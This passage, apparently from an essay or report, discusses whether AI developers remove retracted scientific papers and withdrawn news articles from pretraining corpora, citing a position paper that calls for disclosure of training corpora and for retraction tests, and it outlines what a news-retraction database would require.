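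No developer seems to have documented checking a pretraining corpus against a retraction database, although some may do it without saying so. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that do research, calls for mandatory disclosure of training corpora and for tests of whether a system takes retractions into account. Disclosure would at least show which developers remove retracted papers.

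For news, somebody would first have to build the database. Each entry would need the article's original text as well as its web address, because the address wouldn't help a developer find reprints on other sites. A developer could use the text with the matching method of Waight and colleagues to find copies, though not thorough rewrites. Newspapers would also have to report the articles they withdraw, and an outlet that prefers to delete an embarrassing article quietly has little reason to report it.
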